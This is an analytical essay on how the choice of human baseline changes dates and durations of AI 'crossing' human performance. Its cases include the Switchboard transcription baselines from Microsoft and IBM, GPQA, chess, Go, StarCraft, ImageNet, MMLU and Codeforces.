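Models get scores only when somebody tests them, so even a perfectly measured crossing date is the date of an event such as a launch, and AI may have had the ability earlier. Before o1, the last model to raise the GPQA Diamond record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 84 days earlier. AI could have become good enough to beat the PhD holders at any time in those 12 weeks, perhaps in a model that OpenAI was still testing. If every day is equally likely, the standard deviation is 84 / √12, or about 24 days, slightly more than the three weeks of uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

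The choice of database can add further delay. When Epoch AI runs a benchmark itself, it includes only models it can access, which excludes those that companies use only internally. Its own results therefore can't show a crossing by an unreleased model like the o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

If a model already beats the human score when a benchmark is published, as GPT-4 beat the non-expert score on GPQA, the publication date is only the latest possible date for the crossing. Finding the actual date requires testing earlier models.

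### The two human error rates for Switchboard

The best-documented case of a company changing a crossing date by measuring people again comes from speech recognition. Switchboard is a collection of recorded phone calls between strangers. Researchers usually test their systems on about two hours of it and count mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

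Lower is better, so a system passes the human baseline by getting below it.

People had long cited a human error rate of 4% for transcribing conversational speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that number to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the test calls without comment. As usual, one person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript. The resulting error rate was 5.9%.

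In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had also reached an error rate of 5.9%, down from 6.3% a month earlier. "We've reached human parity," said its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang. A revised version of the paper lowered the rate to 5.8%, but *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) found no statistically significant difference between the system and the transcribers.

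Researchers at IBM thought a 5.9% error rate was high for people, so they had the speech company Appen repeat the measurement with much more effort (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). Appen chose three transcribers based on their past work, taught them the conventions of the official transcripts and had a fourth person check their transcripts. The three transcribers' error rates were 5.3% to 6.1% before the check and 5.1% to 5.6% after it.

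IBM used the best of the three transcribers as its human baseline. Its own system had an error rate of 5.5%, so it could have claimed to beat Microsoft's transcribers, but IBM (2017) announced on March 8 that human parity was actually 5.1% and that nobody had reached it.

Microsoft got there in August. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, report an error rate of 5.1%, and Microsoft acknowledged the new baseline in its announcement. Using only the systems from these two companies, the dates are:

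| Human baseline | Error rate | When a system matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's usual transcription company | 5.9% | October 2016 |
| Appen's least accurate transcriber, after checking | 5.6% | March 2017 |
| Average of Appen's three, after checking | 5.3% | August 2017 |
| Appen's most accurate transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | August 2017 |

The new baseline was 0.8 points lower, which moved the date by ten months because the record was improving by only about one point a year. At that rate, each tenth of a point moved the date by more than five weeks.

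An ordinary error bar would have understated how much the human baseline could vary. The test has about 21,400 words, which gives Microsoft's baseline a standard error of roughly 0.16 points and a 95% interval of 5.6% to 6.2%. IBM's baseline of 5.1% is well outside that interval. Both companies used the same recordings, so the gap came from the choice of transcribers and the effort they made. IBM also picked its best transcriber using the test results, which favors a lucky score, just as a leaderboard does.

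The disagreement was far larger on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3%, and IBM's best had 6.8%. Microsoft's system, at 11.0%, had narrowly beaten Microsoft's transcribers, while Saon and colleagues called parity on these calls "a distant dream". One likely reason for the gap between the baselines is that IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard only short fragments like those given to its system. Using fragments for both makes the comparison more equal but the human baseline weaker.

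Stolcke and Droppo call human accuracy a "moving target", since more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss difficult passages, would presumably do better. Cheaper transcripts can also be less accurate. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, bought transcripts from commercial services. One company's $2.75-a-minute service had an error rate of 4.3%, while its 79-cent "first draft" service had an error rate of 13%. About 97% of the words in each transcript were right, but the cheaper one left out many more words.

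Faria and colleagues also had a linguist correct the official transcripts, in which every contraction had been automatically expanded, so that "I'm" became "I am". With these corrections and looser scoring rules, the best system's error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, well below the rates of all the commercial human services they tried. The 5.9% and 5.1% baselines come from the old scoring, so comparing them with 2.3% would exaggerate the system's lead.

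### What to state with the date

A reader needs five facts to judge a claimed crossing: the reference group, the sample size, the interval around the human score, the question set and the date of the model. For two of the best-known claims, they are:

| | GPQA Diamond | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | People with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | Professional transcribers doing routine work for Microsoft |
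| Sample size | 198 questions, unknown number of people | About 21,400 words, unknown number of people |
| Human score and 95% interval | 69.7% (63% to 76%), from questions only | 5.9% errors (5.6% to 6.2%), from words only |
| Question set | Same questions for people and models | Same audio fragments for people and the system |
| Model and date | o1-preview, announced and released on September 12, 2024 | Research system, announced in October 2016 |

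Both intervals are too narrow because they leave out differences between people. Nobody outside the companies can correct them without knowing how many people took part and how much their scores varied.

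## Does the choice of baseline change how fast AI appears to cross the human range?

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the baselines chosen for the bottom and top of that range. Someone who measures from beginner to world champion will report a slower crossing than someone who measures from weak professional to strong professional, even if both look at the same models. Published durations range from a few months to half a century.

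### Decades for games, three years for photographs

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts estimated how long computers took to get from a low human level to a high one:

| Task | Low baseline | High baseline | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Highest-rated player ever | 1957–2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Top-ranked player | before 1987–2017 | over 30 years |
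| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game | Strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 years |

For English draughts, or checkers, AI Impacts gives a duration of over 30 years.

The chess estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It starts with a program rated about 800 Elo in 1957 and ends with Rybka, rated 2902 in 2006. Rybka's rating was higher than Garry Kasparov's 2851, the human record at the time, and Magnus Carlsen's later record of 2882. AI Impacts didn't count Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov as the end of the crossing, because the winner of one match doesn't necessarily have the higher rating. Counting it would reduce the duration from 49 years to 40.

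The start date is less certain. The rating of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Using a stronger low baseline changes the crossing time more than choosing between these start dates. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts from the best program on a Swedish rating list in 1984, rated 1631, and finds that programs passed the best humans by 2005. The average player is rated about 1500, so programs took about 21 years to go from slightly above average to superhuman, less than half as long as they took from beginner level. It may have taken somewhat longer, since the list only began in 1984.

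For Go, the date when AI passed even the low baseline is uncertain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, explains that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Informed guesses, including one by the developer of a successful Go program, suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so AI could have taken from 30 to 49 years to cross the human range.

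The end date is more certain. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which implies a lead of about 360 Elo points. The new version would have been weaker than Ke Jie only if the May version was more than 360 points below him, which is unlikely because it had just beaten him.

The estimate for StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, uses a high baseline below the best human. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the crossing when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had apparently come 13th in that year's championship standings. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar later placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, so more than a hundred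 people could still have been at its level or above. If the high baseline is the best human, as in chess, the crossing took longer than 21 years.

The crossing would take longer still if AI had to play at human speed. Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, and Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. The start date is also questionable, because it relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs and concerns the original game, while AlphaStar played the sequel.

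### Six people and ImageNet

The three-year estimate for ImageNet is an outlier, and it depends on very few people. For the untrained level, AI Impacts researchers and a few of their friends took the test with no time limit. The five of them got between 74% and 89% of the photographs right, and AI Impacts used the median, 81%. The trained level is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, who got 5.1% of the photographs wrong.

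AlexNet, which won the contest in the fall of 2012, was the first program to beat the median of the five, with an error rate of 15.3%. AI Impacts ends the crossing with a Microsoft program from December 2015. But an earlier Microsoft program had beaten Karpathy in February 2015, less than two and a half years after AlexNet's win.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts' question, uses different endpoints. It starts in 2013, when programs made about twice as many errors as Karpathy, and ends in 2017, when they made about half as many. It also treats Karpathy's score as the average human level, whereas AI Impacts treats it as the level of trained people.

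The yearly contest results give rough durations for several combinations:

| Low baseline | High baseline | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five (89%) | Karpathy (94.9%) | 2013 or 2014 to 2015 | 1–2 years |
| Median of the five (81%) | Karpathy (94.9%) | 2012–2015 | 3 years |
| Worst of the five (74%) | Karpathy (94.9%) | 2011–2015 | 4 years |
| Twice Karpathy's error rate (about 90%) | Half his error rate (about 97%) | 2013–2017 | 4 years |
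| Worst of the five (74%) | Half his error rate (about 97%) | 2011–2017 | 6 years |

With the same model scores, the crossing takes anywhere from one year to six, depending on the human baseline. A larger group would probably have included someone who scored lower than all five people. The winning model in the first contest, in 2010, scored about 72%, so a person who scored 70% would have been behind from the start. But even the longest of these crossings is much shorter than the one in chess.

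### How wide is the human range?

These durations matter in a long-running debate about how much warning people will have before AI far exceeds them. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the width of the human range determines how much time the world has between AI useful enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human existence.

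Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the human range is tiny. The "village idiot" and Einstein have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. If so, engineers who have built a machine as capable as the village idiot have already done nearly all the work needed to build one as capable as Einstein.

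The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the conclusion about timing in a TED talk excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge research center. He expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot. He then expects it to pass Ed Witten, a leading physicist, "a few moments later".

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that similar brains need not produce similar performance. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

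AI Impacts also offers a reason why similar brains might perform so differently. Every generation introduces new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people always carry some. A brain can therefore work badly because of a few faulty parts, just as one broken part can stop a car. The broken car is almost identical to a working one, but that doesn't make a working car easy to design. For the same reason, the small physical difference between an ordinary brain and Einstein's doesn't show how much work it would take to get AI from one level to the other.

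This argument weakens Yudkowsky's case for a fast crossing but doesn't establish a slow one. AI Impacts accepts that people would vary widely whether or not intelligence is easy to improve, so the variation is little evidence about the pace of AI. The evidence for a slow crossing is therefore mainly how long AI took to cross the human range on past tasks, and AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games.

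The long crossings may be explained by the fact that brains did not evolve to play board games. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares a person playing chess to a powerful gaming computer that can only run Minecraft, so its owner has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Most people would then use only a small fraction of their brainpower on chess, while masters would use much more, which would make the human range unusually wide. But the essay also notes that driving uses abilities that brains did evolve for, and self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers in 2017.

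The choice of tasks also biases the historical evidence. A reader of Slate Star Codex remarked that people hold contests between humans and computers only when both have a chance of winning, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. Suppose that every year AI enters the human range on two new tasks, and takes 30 years to cross it on one and one year on the other. At any time, about 30 slow crossings and one fast crossing would be under way, so anyone who looked for tasks on which people and machines were closely matched would find almost only slow crossings.

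Yudkowsky and Bostrom's claim is also about the size of the human range relative to everything below and above it, so the number of years AI takes to cross the range isn't enough to test the claim. In ImageNet-style classification, AI took about 14 years to reach AI Impacts' untrained level and 3 more to cross the range, and by 2020 it had spent at least 5 years beyond it. The crossing took about 14% of that time, which fits their claim fairly well. The chess results are close to the opposite of what they claim. The crossing took 49 of the 63 years from 1957 to 2020, or 78%, and the first complete program may already have played like a beginner.

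Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long the crossing would take, though he considers it short compared with AI's 75-year history. He also suggested that AI may have reached village-idiot level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. A later start makes the crossing shorter, so this argument about brains also depends partly on the choice of low baseline.

### "Rapid crossings" between 2023 and 2026

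*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster pace. It reports "rapid crossings" and finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years.

Only the end of that interval is a human baseline. The start, "well below expert", isn't tied to a fixed score or a group of people. On GPQA, Margondai and colleagues start from 39%, the best model's score when the benchmark came out, which was already above the non-experts' 34%. They measure how quickly AI closed the remaining gap to experts, while AI Impacts tries to measure how long AI takes to cross the whole range from beginner to champion.

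Their other examples have similar limits. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI went from a silver-medal score to a gold-medal score in a year, but silver is already an elite standard. In a study of difficult medical cases, an AI system diagnosed at least 80% correctly, compared with 20% for 21 physicians. The study doesn't show when the crossing began, and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, the best 2025 model matched or beat the experts on just under half of the tasks, so it had not clearly crossed the baseline.

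Margondai and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and give more weight to externally checked results. They also limit their claim about speed to completed crossings. Their record covers only about three years, which is too short for a ten-year crossing to begin and end. In 2026, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, and that crossing will count only if they complete it. A list of recently completed crossings therefore favors fast ones, although AI Impacts' historical cases may favor slow ones.

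Some of the older crossings were also fast when measured over a similarly narrow range. Slate Star Codex notes that no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game as of September 2015, and that one beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. That crossing took about six months, compared with more than 30 years when measured from beginner level. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI Impacts estimates that computers took two or three years to go from matching a weaker champion to surpassing the best one, but guesses that crossing the whole human range would take at least a decade.

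### Crossings that began before the benchmark existed

Many recent benchmarks can't show when AI began to cross the human range, because models had already passed the low baseline when the benchmark came out. When MMLU was released, for example, GPT-3 already scored about 10 points above the crowd workers. Benchmark makers want questions that are hard for current models, and those are usually hard for ordinary people too.

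The problem seems to be getting worse. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that language models took roughly three years to exceed 90% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems published in 2021, but that frontier models now do very well on new math datasets as soon as the datasets are released. If a model has already passed both the low and the high baseline when a dataset is released, the crossing appears to take no time.

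When only the low baseline has a hidden date, the observed duration is a minimum:

true duration = observed duration + time between passing the low baseline and publication

Announced AI scores on GPQA rose from above the non-experts' 34% to above the highest expert score of 81.2% in the 13 months after the benchmark's publication in November 2023. But GPT-4 had been on sale since March 2023. If its first version would have scored about as well as the version tested in the GPQA paper, the crossing took at least 21 months. Testing older models is a more reliable way to date the start of the crossing than extending the trend line backward, because scores on a multiple-choice test can't fall much below the level expected from guessing.

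Chess has less of this problem. If the first complete program really was rated about 800, the record covers nearly the whole human range.

### Long tails and low ceilings

At the other end of the range, a few exceptional people can make the crossing much longer. Chess professionals have ratings of about 2200, and the human record is 2882. The 682 points between them make up a third of the range from beginner to record holder, though very few players reach that part of it. If programs had improved at a steady pace from 1957 to 2006, they would have spent 16 of the 49 years crossing that last third.

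With a tail like this, saying that AI beats "almost everyone" is misleading about how far it has left to go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the best AI systems could already "solidly beat all but the very best programmers" on competitive coding questions. That was a fair summary of o3's Codeforces rating of 2724, but the highest-rated person was 1,285 points ahead. That gap is larger than the one between the "Expert" rank and o3.

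Sometimes the upper baseline is beyond any person's ability. For limit hold'em, a form of poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. By then, Polaris, a program developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. If those professionals are the upper baseline, the crossing took roughly ten years.

Benchmarks scored in percentages have the opposite problem, because the cap at 100% leaves no room for a long tail. If a typical expert scores 96% on an easy test and the best expert scores 99%, a single new model might pass both. On a harder test in the same subject, the same two people might score 40% and 90%, and models might need a year or more to get from one score to the other. The easy test hides most of the difference between the experts, so models appear to cross the human range faster.

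Errors in the answer key lower MMLU's score ceiling further, to about 93.5%. That is less than 4 points above the estimated expert score, so the test can hardly distinguish a good specialist from the best in the world.

### Which benchmark did AI cross fastest?

The answer can depend on whether the range is narrow or wide. In the table, the narrow range runs between two expert-level baselines, and the wide range runs from the lowest available human baseline to the highest. The crossing dates take announced results into account, including scores from majority voting. Including those scores moves the start of GPQA's narrow crossing from September 2024 to June 2024.

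| Benchmark | Narrow range | Duration | Wide range | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Expert validators, all questions, to expert validators, Diamond | 6 months | Non-experts to expert validators, Diamond | at least 13 months |
| Codeforces | "Expert" to "Grandmaster" | 3 months | Median user to highest-rated user | more than 26 months |
| MMMU | Lowest expert level to middle level | 7 months | Lowest expert level to highest level | up to 21 months |
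| MMLU | Expert estimate adjusted for wrong keys to original estimate | 9 months | Crowd workers to original expert estimate | at least 3½ years |

AI crossed the narrow human range on Codeforces in less than half the time it needed on MMMU, but the wide range took longer on Codeforces because human performance there has a long tail. Models took at most 21 months to pass the best students on MMMU. They had still not caught up with the best Codeforces user 26 months after passing the median one.

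The narrow range on Codeforces is open to dispute. If AlphaCode 2 counts as an "Expert", the time AI took to cross the range grows from 3 months to 12, and Codeforces goes from the fastest crossing to the slowest. The range on MMMU is wider but still not very wide, because its lowest human baseline comes from college seniors answering questions in their own subject. A baseline from the general public might add enough time to make MMMU slower than Codeforces again.

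MMLU comes last under both definitions, unless AlphaCode 2 counts. But even its wide range took only about four years to cross, or perhaps five or six if the hidden start is included, compared with 49 years for chess. MMLU's "experts" are not the best in the world, so the comparison favors the newer models. Progress has still been faster, since the choice of baseline is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 years.

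A fair ranking would need the same human range on every benchmark. The world-population scale that Romero and colleagues propose could in principle supply one. Every crossing might start when a model can answer questions that one person in 10 can answer, and end when it can answer questions that only one in 10,000 can. Codeforces' median user would then no longer serve as a low baseline, since most people can't program. But the scale depends on language models' guesses about humanity, which are hardest to check for abilities as rare as one in 10,000.
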